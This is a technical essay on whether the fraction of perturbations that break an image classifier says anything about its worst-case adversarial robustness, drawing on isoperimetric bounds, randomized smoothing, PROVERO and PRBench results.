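3. The worst position for x* is a corner of the box, where half of each side is lost. For m/L up to 2ε, at least a cube with sides of m/L remains inside.
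4. The box has sides of 2ε, and therefore

v ≥ (m / (2Lε))^n.

It follows that if v is below (m/(2Lε))^n, no input in the box violates the property by m or more, though violations by a smaller margin remain possible.

When m/L = 0.1ε, the threshold is 0.05ⁿ. For n = 5 this is about 3 × 10^-7. If 9.6 million uniform random samples contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that v is below the threshold and so that no violation with this margin exists. A small network can process that many inputs quickly. For n = 784 the threshold is 10^-1020, and the same argument would need about 3 × 10^1020 samples.

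A cleverer proof cannot raise the threshold without further assumptions. Let c be a corner of the box and consider the score

s(x) = m − L · max |x_i − c_i|.

This score changes exactly as steeply as L permits, and its violations exactly fill a cube with sides of m/L, so v equals the bound. A network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, can compute the score exactly. For less extreme networks, the bound can be very loose. In the worked example, L is 1 and the largest margin in the box is ε/2, so the bound is 0.25^n. For 784 inputs that is 10^-472, while the true fraction is 10^-141. Knowing that the boundary was flat would therefore give a much tighter bound, but a fraction of 10^-141 is still too small to detect by sampling.

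A simpler argument also limits the score, without any measurement of volume. The clean input does not violate the property, so its score is below zero, and because no input value changes by more than ε, the score stays below Lε throughout the box. The inequality above limits the largest score to 2Lε·v^(1/n), which improves on Lε only if v is smaller than 2^-n. For five inputs, v must be below 3%, which a few hundred samples can support. For MNIST it must be below 10^-236, and for CIFAR-10 below 10^-925. A certificate that v is below one in a million limits the largest score to 0.13Lε with five inputs. With 784 inputs the limit is 1.97Lε, which is weaker than the Lε limit that needs no samples.

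The same calculation applies to the tolerance of Robey and colleagues. Their criterion replaces the highest loss in the region with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. If the loss has steepness limit L, its true maximum can exceed this level by at most 2Lε·ρ^(1/n). With ρ = 1%, this gap is at most 0.80Lε for five inputs and 1.99Lε for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. The loss cannot vary by more than 2Lε across the whole box anyway, so controlling this level for an MNIST image places almost no limit on the worst case.

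## Does a measurable violation fraction show that a violation is near?

A tiny violation fraction does not rule out a nearby violation, as the 784-input classifier with v = 10^-141 showed. Inferring a nearby violation from a measurable fraction is more promising. If a few million random samples from the region include some violations, v is probably not far below one in a million. In high dimensions, a violating set of that size comes close to almost every point of the region, whatever network produced it. This is the best argument for the measure, but it applies only to typical random points, and the clean input is not one of them.

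### Most random points are close to a violation

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a theorem about Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each input value. Let μ be the probability that the noisy input violates the property. If μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy inputs lie within a Euclidean distance of

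−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

from a violation. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. The theorem is a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and the argument runs as follows.

1. Take all sets with probability μ and expand each by the same distance. The set that gains the least probability is a half-space.
2. A half-space with probability μ begins at distance −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) from the clean input, because the noise along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ.
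3. Expanding the half-space by that distance brings its boundary to the clean input, so it then contains half of the noise.
4. Any other set with probability μ contains at least half of the noise after the same expansion.

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and a violation fraction μ = 1%, half of the noisy inputs are within 0.23 of a violation. This is unremarkable in three dimensions, where a typical noisy input is only 0.17 from the clean one. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a typical noisy input is 5.54 from the clean one, yet half of the noisy images are still within 0.23 of a violation.

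A similar limit holds for uniform noise in a box. Ding and colleagues give an isoperimetric inequality for sets that fill at least half of a cube. To use it for a small violating set, suppose that more than half of the box is farther than t from every violation. If we expand this far-off part by t, it still contains no violation, so it covers at most 1 − v of the box. The inequality also sets a minimum for the share that it covers. The two limits are compatible only if

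t ≤ ε·√(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(1 − v) ≈ 0.80ε·Φ⁻¹(1 − v).

At least half of the box therefore lies within this distance of a violation. For v = 10^-6, the distance is 3.8ε, and applying the inequality again shows that 99% of the box lies within 5.7ε. By comparison, a typical random point in the CIFAR-10 box is 32ε from the centre and about 45ε from another random point. At the usual radius of 8/255, random noise changes a photograph by a length of about 1.0, and a further change of length 0.12 is enough to reach a violation from at least half of the noisy versions.

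The limit is the same in five dimensions, but it is almost useless there because no two points of the box are more than 4.5ε apart. The limit depends only weakly on v, rising from 3.8ε to 5.6ε as v falls from 10^-6 to 10^-12.

Inputs made of zeros and ones follow the same pattern. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied uniformly random n-bit strings and measured distance by the number of flipped bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all strings, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can make it wrong on half. For an image of 10,000 black or white pixels, this means 117 flips, whereas two random images differ in about 5,000 pixels. Diochnos et al. point out that such bounds do not cover the distributions that generate real images.

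### Two spheres, where the data are typical points

If the clean inputs are themselves random points of the region, the theorems apply to them directly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built such a dataset, which later work calls adversarial spheres. One class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1, and the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, so the error rate on a sphere is the share of its surface that the network misclassifies.

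In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network then classified 10 million new random points from each sphere without an error. The researchers put its error rate below one in 10 million, but 10 million samples without an error support an upper limit of about 3 in 10 million for each sphere, at 95% confidence.

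They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that moved the point back onto its sphere after every step, so that its correct class never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, this attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions. Below 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors from any of its 100 starting points, though some may still have existed. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at around 0.7.

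Their theorem explains why errors so rare can be so close. Let μ be the error rate on the inner sphere. The average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

regardless of the network. The errors stay as far away as possible if they form a single cap around one pole, but most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost that far. With n = 500 and μ = 3 × 10^-7, the limit is 0.22. The measured 0.18 is below this, and a single cap at that average distance would have an error rate of about 3 in 100,000. The network's errors therefore came as close to typical points as those of a cap at least a hundred times larger.

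Gilmer and colleagues also compared networks by training three designs on five amounts of data, four times each. At several stages of training, they measured each network's error rate and average distance to an error. In all 60 networks, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for the measured error rate. This held for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as well as for a much simpler one. On this dataset, a measured error rate predicts the distance to an error, even across designs. The comparison leaves out networks that became too accurate to measure their error rate with a million samples.

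The simplest design shows what such a network can hide. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. The text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10^-20, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10^-11. For a random point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small average out. An attacker can shift the point towards the axes with bad coefficients. The theorem still limits the average distance to 0.41 for an error rate of 10^-20, so 10 million samples without an error are no evidence that errors are far away.

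### The clean input is not a typical point

In a region around an image, the clean input sits at the centre, far from almost all of the volume. To see how little v then reveals, suppose a network violates the property at every point of an L2 ball that is at least d from the clean input, and nowhere else. The safe inner ball fills (d/ε)^n of the volume. Solving v = 1 − (d/ε)^n for d gives

d = ε(1 − v)^(1/n).

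Let d be the distance from the clean input to the nearest violation. The ball of radius d around the input contains no violations, so it fills at most a fraction 1 − v of the ball of radius ε. This gives d ≤ ε(1 − v)^(1/n), and we can't conclude anything stronger without an assumption about the shape of the violating set. The same formula holds for a box and L∞ distance. For CIFAR-10 and v = 10^-3, the bound is d ≤ 0.9999997ε. Even if 99% of the ball violates the property, the bound only tightens to d ≤ 0.9985ε.

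The half-space model gives a much shorter distance. In high dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 10^-3 of the ball's volume lies about 3.09 standard deviations from the centre, or 3.09ε/√(n + 2). For CIFAR-10, that is 0.056ε.

| | n = 5 | n = 784 (MNIST) | n = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible d for v = 10^-3, any shape | 0.9998ε | 0.999999ε | 0.9999997ε |
| d for v = 10^-3, flat boundary | 0.90ε | 0.11ε | 0.056ε |
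| d for v = 10^-6, flat boundary | 0.99ε | 0.17ε | 0.086ε |

Assuming a flat boundary hardly changes the calculated distance to a violation in five dimensions, but it shortens that distance by a factor of 18 for CIFAR-10. The conclusion that a violation is near therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the boundary.

### How flat are the boundaries of trained networks?

For a flat boundary under Gaussian noise, the distance from the clean input to the boundary is exactly −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the noise level and μ is the violating fraction. Ford and colleagues tested this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks trained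 on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD examples. Most results were close to the prediction. The PGD-trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

They also started PGD from noisy copies of the images, where the isoperimetric limit holds without any assumption about the boundary. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the largest possible for the network's error rate.

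The good fit for clean images partly reflects how Ford and colleagues plotted it. Each point is a median over 50 images, which hides variation between images, and the PGD search stopped at a distance of 1. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. The paper gives the predicted distance to an error as 0.081, but its formula yields 0.115, and PGD found an error at 0.159.

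The other image is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which predicts an error at a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. A flat boundary at 0.024 would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Either the network mislabelled far more of the noisy copies than the 0.1% it called poodles, or the nearest error lies in a region that random noise rarely reaches.

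Errors in the half-space model matter less for estimating the distance d than for estimating the fraction v, because d depends only weakly on v. For the CIFAR-10 images of Sutton and colleagues, the model is off by a factor of several thousand in v but by less than a factor of two in d. For the few ImageNet photographs that flipped, however, d is still off by a factor of more than ten, so an estimate of d from v can be badly wrong for an individual image.

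### What noise guarantees about a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing turns a measured fraction into a proven radius, but the radius belongs to the smoothed classifier g and not to the base classifier f, the trained network whose answers under Gaussian noise decide the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns a class with probability p > ½ under this noise, g returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

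R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 1 − μ, this equals −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), the distance to the nearest violation of f in the half-space model. The formulas match because a half-space is the worst case in the proof. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy copies also move by δ. Among all base classifiers that return the class with probability p at the original input, the one that loses the most probability has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also showed that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

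The two-input networks from the start show how f and g differ. Under noise with σ = 0.2, network A fails with probability 3.0%, so smoothing it certifies a radius of 0.38. But network A itself has a violation at distance 0.1, so applying the certificate to it would overestimate its safe distance almost fourfold. Network B fails with probability 0.13%, which gives a radius of 0.60. This radius matches network B's true distance to a violation because its boundary is flat.

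The guarantee fits the earlier finding that a small enough violating fraction can rule out violations if the score cannot change too steeply. For an ordinary network with 784 inputs, the fraction had to be below about 10^-1020. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) notes that the smoothing guarantee also follows from a Lipschitz constant, because Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Averaging over noise therefore limits the steepness of a quantity that sampling can measure, and the limit does not depend on n. About 100,000 samples are enough for a useful certificate.

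On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, using noise with σ = 0.25. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this noise typically has length 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius. They trained the base network on noisy images because it has to recognise them. Each certificate took 110 seconds. By their formula, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if the base network gives the same answer on every sample, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 220,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

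The certificate shows that g's answer is constant but doesn't show that it is correct. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give an example where the data lie in two discs of radius 1 with centres four units apart. The base classifier returns "left" inside the left disc and "right" everywhere else, so it makes no errors on the data. With σ = 1.5, most noisy copies of any point land outside the left disc, so the smoothed classifier returns "right" everywhere, which makes it perfectly robust but wrong on half of the data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models in general, and notes that Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 balls. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still describes it as the leading method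 for L2 certification.

### Does adversarial hardness rank networks?

Most networks run without smoothing, and for them the link between fraction and distance has to be measured. The largest set of measurements comes from PROVERO, a sampling tool by Baluta and colleagues. To find an image's adversarial hardness, PROVERO tests at different radii whether the violation fraction is below a threshold. Baluta and colleagues set both the threshold and the error tolerance to 10^-3, with 99% confidence.

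They computed the hardness for 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet networks, with 25 images per network. For the same images, they measured the smallest perturbation that two attacks needed, PGD (L∞ distance) and Carlini–Wagner (L2 distance). Both attacks use the network's gradients, whereas PROVERO uses only its answers. For each network, they calculated the correlation between hardness and attack distance across its images. The average correlation over all 38 networks was 0.858 for PGD. For Carlini–Wagner they report 0.844, although the values in their table average 0.835.

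| | Correlation with PGD | Correlation with Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 33 MNIST networks | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Average of five ImageNet networks | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet (ImageNet) | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| convSuper, DiffAI training (MNIST) | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The correlation is weaker on ImageNet, where it would be most useful because exact verification of such large networks is infeasible. The lowest value is for an MNIST network trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to prove robust. A correlation of 0.39 means that hardness accounts for about 15% of the variation in attack distance. Baluta and colleagues state that all correlations are significant at the 1% level, but with 25 images a correlation this low has a p-value of about 6%.

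So in most of these networks, images with low hardness tend to have a nearby violation. Baluta and colleagues also propose using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. The 38 correlations don't support this use, because each compares images within a single network. If the conversion factor between hardness and distance differs between two networks, hardness can rank them in the wrong order even when it correlates perfectly with distance within each.

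Two linear MNIST classifiers with L∞ boxes are enough to show this. Suppose the first uses a single pixel and the second weights all 784 pixels equally. At a threshold of 10^-3, the first classifier's hardness is 1.002 times the distance to the nearest violation for every image, and the second's is about 15.7 times the distance. Let the average distance be 0.10 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

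| | One-pixel classifier | Equal-weight classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest violation | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average adversarial hardness | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Correlation across images | 1 | 1 |

Hardness makes the second classifier look three times as robust, although an attacker needs only a fifth of the perturbation to break it.

The evidence on whether this happens with real networks is mixed. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attacks. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise either, so a simple noise test would have given reason to doubt them all. Measuring the violation fraction may be a good way to expose defences that only make gradients useless to an attacker.

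The ranking of training methods that do work is less stable. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images raised the noise level a network tolerates by more than training on PGD examples did, while PGD training increased the distance to the nearest error by more. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, too, the network that did better against PGD did worse under noise. An MNIST network trained on PGD examples became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat. Gilmer and colleagues report a similar reversal for ordinary test error on MNIST. A standard network with 0.7% test error had an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, while a PGD-trained network with twice the test error had an estimated distance of 5.0.

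A direct test of the ranking claim would correlate the average hardness of each PROVERO network with its average attack distance, across networks with the same input size. The MNIST part of the experiment already produced the data for 33 networks. The five ImageNet networks are too few for a reliable answer.

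## Does the fraction describe an attacker, or only chance?

Whether a buyer should ask for the violation fraction v or a distance depends on where the bad inputs come from, even if fractions could be reliably converted to distances. If bad inputs occur by chance, v is the failure rate. If an attacker can only guess, v is the chance that each guess succeeds. If the attacker can search for bad inputs, even a tiny v offers no protection.

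### Noise, guesses and searches

Suppose noise perturbs each input uniformly at random within the input region. By definition, the network is then expected to fail on a share v of the inputs. A camera network that classifies ten images a second with v = 10^-6 would fail about once every 28 hours. This rate applies to a deployed system only if the assumed distribution matches that of the inputs it receives in use.

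An attacker who can only submit random inputs faces the same odds on every try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in q tries is

1 − (1 − v)^q.

If v = 10^-6, an attacker has a 50% chance of finding at least one violating input after about 693,000 random tries, and a 63% chance after a million. A million tries take about 17 minutes on a private copy of the network that handles 1,000 images a second. Once attackers find a violating input, they can submit it as often as they like, whereas random noise rarely produces the same failure twice.

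The v in this formula is for a single image. Suppose one image in ten has v = 10% and the others have no violations. The average v is 1%, and using that average in the formula with 100 tries gives a 63% chance of success. But the attacker can break only one image in ten. If they can choose which image to attack, they will almost certainly succeed.

Repetition also helps against defences that add randomness, because an attacker can resubmit an input until a random draw lets it succeed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this the Nag Factor. If each try has a 5% chance of success, 14 tries give slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. For every defence in the paper, a deterministic version was just as robust.

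An attacker who searches uses each answer to choose the next input. For example, the equal-weight classifier from earlier changes its answer when the average input value rises by half the allowed perturbation. An attacker who can see its score can query the clean input and then change each of the n input values, one at a time. After these n + 1 queries, they know which way to push every value, and one more query changes the classifier's answer.

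| Equal-weight classifier | 5 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under uniform noise | 2.5% | about 10^-141 |
| Expected number of random guesses until a success | 40 | about 10^141 |
| Queries for an attacker who sees the score | 7 | 786 |

So v sets a lower limit on what a searching attacker can do, since anyone who can search can also guess at random, but it sets no upper limit. A large v is therefore a bad sign for a network under any of these threats, but a small v is reassuring only if nobody searches for violating inputs.

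### Is a tolerable failure rate enough?

Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. He argues that in benign environments worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary, especially for large models, and that keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. Safety engineers already work this way when they estimate, for example, how often a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown fails on demand. Zhao cites standards such as IEC 61508, which set limits according to how critical the system is, and the ALARP principle, under which operators reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Some risk always remains, and engineers can use a probability in their risk calculations but not a SAT verdict.

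Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) similarly argue in *PRoA* that worst-case verification may be too pessimistic for realistic applications. They treat the worst case as the special case of tail risk in which the tail probability is zero. Other uses involve no claim about safety. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) estimates the probability that a prediction stays the same under random noise, mainly to help developers understand and debug a model.

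Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, which may include backups and human oversight. This strengthens the argument for a tolerable failure rate when failures happen by chance, but weakens it when an attacker causes them. Suppose that a network and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But an attacker can target both at once, and then multiplying the two rates no longer gives the rate at which both fail.

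The security case also draws on the record of failed defences. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *robust learning* lecture notes, the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference accepted nine papers on empirical adversarial robustness, and other researchers broke seven of the defences before the conference began. In 2020, researchers broke another 13 published defences. Many of these had withstood their authors' own attacks, which are a much stronger test than random noise.

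In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) reply with a hypothetical defence that eliminates 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. Worst-case accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence, so researchers would call the defence broken. Olivier and Raj think it might still be useful where perturbations are harder to craft than on research datasets, or when combined with a defence that eliminates different perturbations.

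A defence that eliminates 99% of violations by volume makes a guessing attacker need 100 times as many tries on average. How much it hinders an attacker who searches depends on which violations remain. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, reducing the violating fraction v from 10^-3 to 10^-5 moves the boundary 38% farther away. Reducing v from 10^-50 to 10^-52 also eliminates 99% of violations, but moves the boundary only 2% farther away. In high dimensions, a defence can therefore eliminate almost all violations by volume and hardly delay an attacker who follows the gradient.

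The safety argument assumes that nobody is searching for violating inputs and that the input model is right. The first assumption is reasonable for a hospital scanner but not for a spam filter or a face-recognition gate. Where it fails, I think a violation fraction cannot support any claim of robustness.

### Training for one threat and testing for the other

The choice of measure would matter less if networks with one kind of robustness usually had the other. *PRBench* tests whether they do on 229 networks, covering seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. Standard training uses clean images, while six adversarial training methods use perturbations found by a search such as PGD. A third group of methods uses random perturbations. Some of these draw one perturbation per image, and others draw several and emphasize the worst. Robey and colleagues proposed emphasizing the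 worst perturbations and did so with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations.

The benchmark also includes AT-PR, a hybrid method from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest neighbourhood of other adversarial examples. This should remove a large volume of violations at once.

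The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a group of strong search attacks, mostly variants of PGD. The noise is uniform in an L∞ box of radius 0.03. I calculated the last column by multiplying clean accuracy by the score under noise, which leaves out the few images that a network gets right only after noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct under noise, as reported | Correct under noise, all test images |
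|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 88.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% |
| CLP, another adversarial method | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 81.1% |

*PRBench* concludes from its reported scores that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and that the reverse does not hold. The table clearly supports the second claim. Training on uniform noise reduces the average violation fraction from 2.36% to 0.88%, but the model still misclassifies every test image under AutoAttack. CVaR training looks better against 20 steps of PGD, with 33.45% accuracy, but a Carlini–Wagner attack of the same length reduces accuracy to zero.

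In a CIFAR-10 box of radius 0.03, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the volume lies about 0.04 from the clean image in Euclidean distance. An attacker who pushes each of the 3,072 values in the best direction can move up to 1.66. Noise training can therefore reach a 1% target while the boundary is only one-fortieth as far away as the attacker can move, and once the target is met, training is unlikely to move the boundary much farther.

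Whether the "for free" half holds depends on which images are counted. Accuracy under attack counts all test images, whereas the reported score under noise counts only those that the network classifies correctly when they are clean. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the noise score excludes the images misclassified when clean. Over all test images, the PGD-trained network is correct on 83.5% of noisy inputs and the standard network on 92.6%. This reverses their order under the reported score, and the network trained on uniform noise has the highest accuracy. The reported score is the right one for judging how stable correct answers are, but a failure rate has to come from the last column.

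*PRBench* defends its choice by arguing that a network deserves no credit for an image it gets "robustly wrong", and it criticises the code of Robey and colleagues for including such images. But Robey and colleagues define their score so that a prediction counts only if it matches the true label. A robustly wrong image therefore counts as a failure and lowers the score, as it should if the score is meant to measure reliability.

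The benchmark's figures for the gap between training and test images are also confusing. For PGD training, the gap in probabilistic robustness is 11.4 points, which would put the training score above 100% if added to the test score of 99.63%. The benchmark probably calculates the gaps over all images, which would give a training score of about 95%.

Among the six adversarially trained networks, the fraction is a poor guide to security. Their accuracy under noise ranges only from 99.27% to 99.63%, and the networks that do better against AutoAttack mostly do slightly worse under noise, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Six networks with such small differences can't establish a negative relationship, but they don't support using the fraction to rank similar networks. The fraction also doesn't cleanly separate adversarial training from noise training. The highest violation fraction among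 the six is 0.73%, for a network with 48.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on uniform noise gives a similar fraction, 0.88%, with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training on Gaussian noise gives a lower one, 0.59%.

*PRBench* suggests there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. This seems right for someone who needs protection against both attackers and random noise. But for someone who faces only random noise, uniform-noise training gives the lowest total failure rate in the table, and each epoch takes 3 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD and 160 for AT-PR.

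### The 2026 method and what its bound implies

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* starts from a lower limit on probabilistic robustness. The formula involves a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between Gaussian noise around the image and a distribution that favours high losses. If we write the divergence out, most of the terms cancel and what is left is Markov's inequality:

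v ≤ (average loss under noise) / (lowest loss of any violating input).

With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the denominator is at least ln 2 (about 0.69), because a network that picks a wrong class gives the right one a probability of at most one half. So an average loss of 0.07 under noise guarantees that v is at most about 10%.

Minimising this bound means minimising the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is ordinary noise training. Yet the method keeps 32.53% accuracy against PGD, far more than noise training does, because the practical algorithm departs from the theory. It generates one perturbation per image with Langevin dynamics, a search that alternates gradient steps with random noise. It then weights each perturbation by e^(−β·loss), but with β = 0.001, the paper's example, a difference of 10 in the loss changes the weight by only 1%. The resulting algorithm is close to adversarial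 training with a different search.

The paper's ablation, which removes the weights, partly supports this interpretation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full method improves probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale by 3.6 percentage points over PGD training, and the new search without the weights improves it by 2.8. On a wider network, the search alone loses 0.7 points and the full method gains 2.2, so the weights account for all of the gain there. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to have this effect, and variation between training runs may have contributed.

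The paper describes the accuracy lost against PGD, about 13 percentage points for the ResNet-18, as consistent with its aims, on the grounds that standard adversarial training concentrates too much on extreme outliers. Someone who expects only noise can ignore this loss, but an attacker searches for exactly those outliers.

### Why a tolerance costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues prove that in one setting, requiring robustness to nearly all perturbations barely reduces accuracy in high dimensions. In this setting, the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform in an L2 ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ. An input counts as robust if the classifier is right on all but a share ρ of its perturbations.

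For the best linear classifier, the share of inputs that fail this test exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error rate by an amount of order 1/√n, for any fixed ρ above zero. With ρ = 0, the excess does not shrink as n grows. The reason is the shape of the ball:

1. A flat boundary near an input cuts a cap off the ball around it. The input passes if it is on the right side and the cap contains at most a share ρ of the volume.
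2. Let c be the distance at which the cap contains exactly ρ. Passing with tolerance ρ at radius ε is then the same as being worst-case robust at the smaller radius c.
3. Random points in the ball have a standard deviation of ε/√(n + 2) along any direction, so for large n, c ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)·ε/√(n + 2).
4. For small c, the number of additional failures is proportional to c and so shrinks as 1/√n.

To put numbers on this, let the classes be equally common, the length of μ be 2, ε be 1 and ρ be 1%.

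| | n = 5 | n = 784 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance c that the tolerance requires | 0.79 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Inputs that fail without any perturbation | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Inputs that fail with a tolerance of 1% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Inputs that fail with no tolerance | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues see high dimension as an advantage for fraction-based robustness. With 784 input dimensions, requiring correctness on 99% of perturbations lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, while requiring it on all of them lowers accuracy by more than 13 points. They also construct learning problems in which worst-case robustness needs many more training examples than robustness that tolerates a fraction of errors, though this shows only that such problems exist.

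By the same numbers, the requirement also seems nearly empty in high dimensions. The required safe distance is 79% of ε in five dimensions but only 4% in 3,072, which almost every correctly classified input has anyway. When the classes are equally common, the formulas of Robey and colleagues give the same best classifier for every tolerance, including zero. The rows of failures in the table therefore come from one classifier judged by three standards.

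I find the second reading more convincing where security is at stake, and the first where the noise is random. The theorem also requires the radius of the L2 ball to stay fixed as n grows, so the noise in each pixel shrinks. Robey and colleagues ran their experiments with L∞ boxes, where the noise per pixel is fixed. In a box, a 1% tolerance requires a Euclidean distance of about 1.34 times the radius in any high dimension, so the required distance need not shrink to zero. But an attacker's reach in the box grows as √n, so there is still a gap between the distance needed for a 1% tolerance and the distance needed to resist an attacker.

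Their results show the gap. On MNIST, 98.54% of test digits were classified correctly on at least 99% of perturbations after their training, and 98.34% after PGD training. Under a PGD attack, accuracy was 26.03% with their training and 94.45% with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, their method clearly led by the tolerant standard, with 88.55% against 82.32%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.71%, slightly below the 1.25% of standard training.

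Even CVaR's lead under noise may not be stable. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adding random perturbations to ordinary training barely changed the result (79.19% against 79.17%). In *PRBench*, training with random perturbations beat CVaR by the same standard, 94.9% to 92.56% of correctly classified images.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between the two extremes. For a number q of at least 1, their measure is

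(average of loss^q over the perturbations)^(1/q).

With q = 1, the measure is the average loss. A larger q gives more weight to high losses, and as q goes to infinity, the measure approaches the highest loss in the region, ignoring sets of zero volume.

If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to v^(1/q). The equal-weight classifier with v = 10^-141 then scores 0.04 at q = 100 and 0.72 at q = 1,000, so a large q turns a tiny fraction into a number that is easier to read. But this adds no information, because for any single image, two networks rank in the same order at every q. A graded loss is more informative because it also takes into account perturbations that come close to a violation.

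Random sampling would still miss the rare high losses that dominate at large q, so Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows gradients. Robey and colleagues object that the measure is hard to compute during training and that q has no clear practical meaning. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network using the measure, its accuracy against PGD was 3.24%, far below that of adversarial training.

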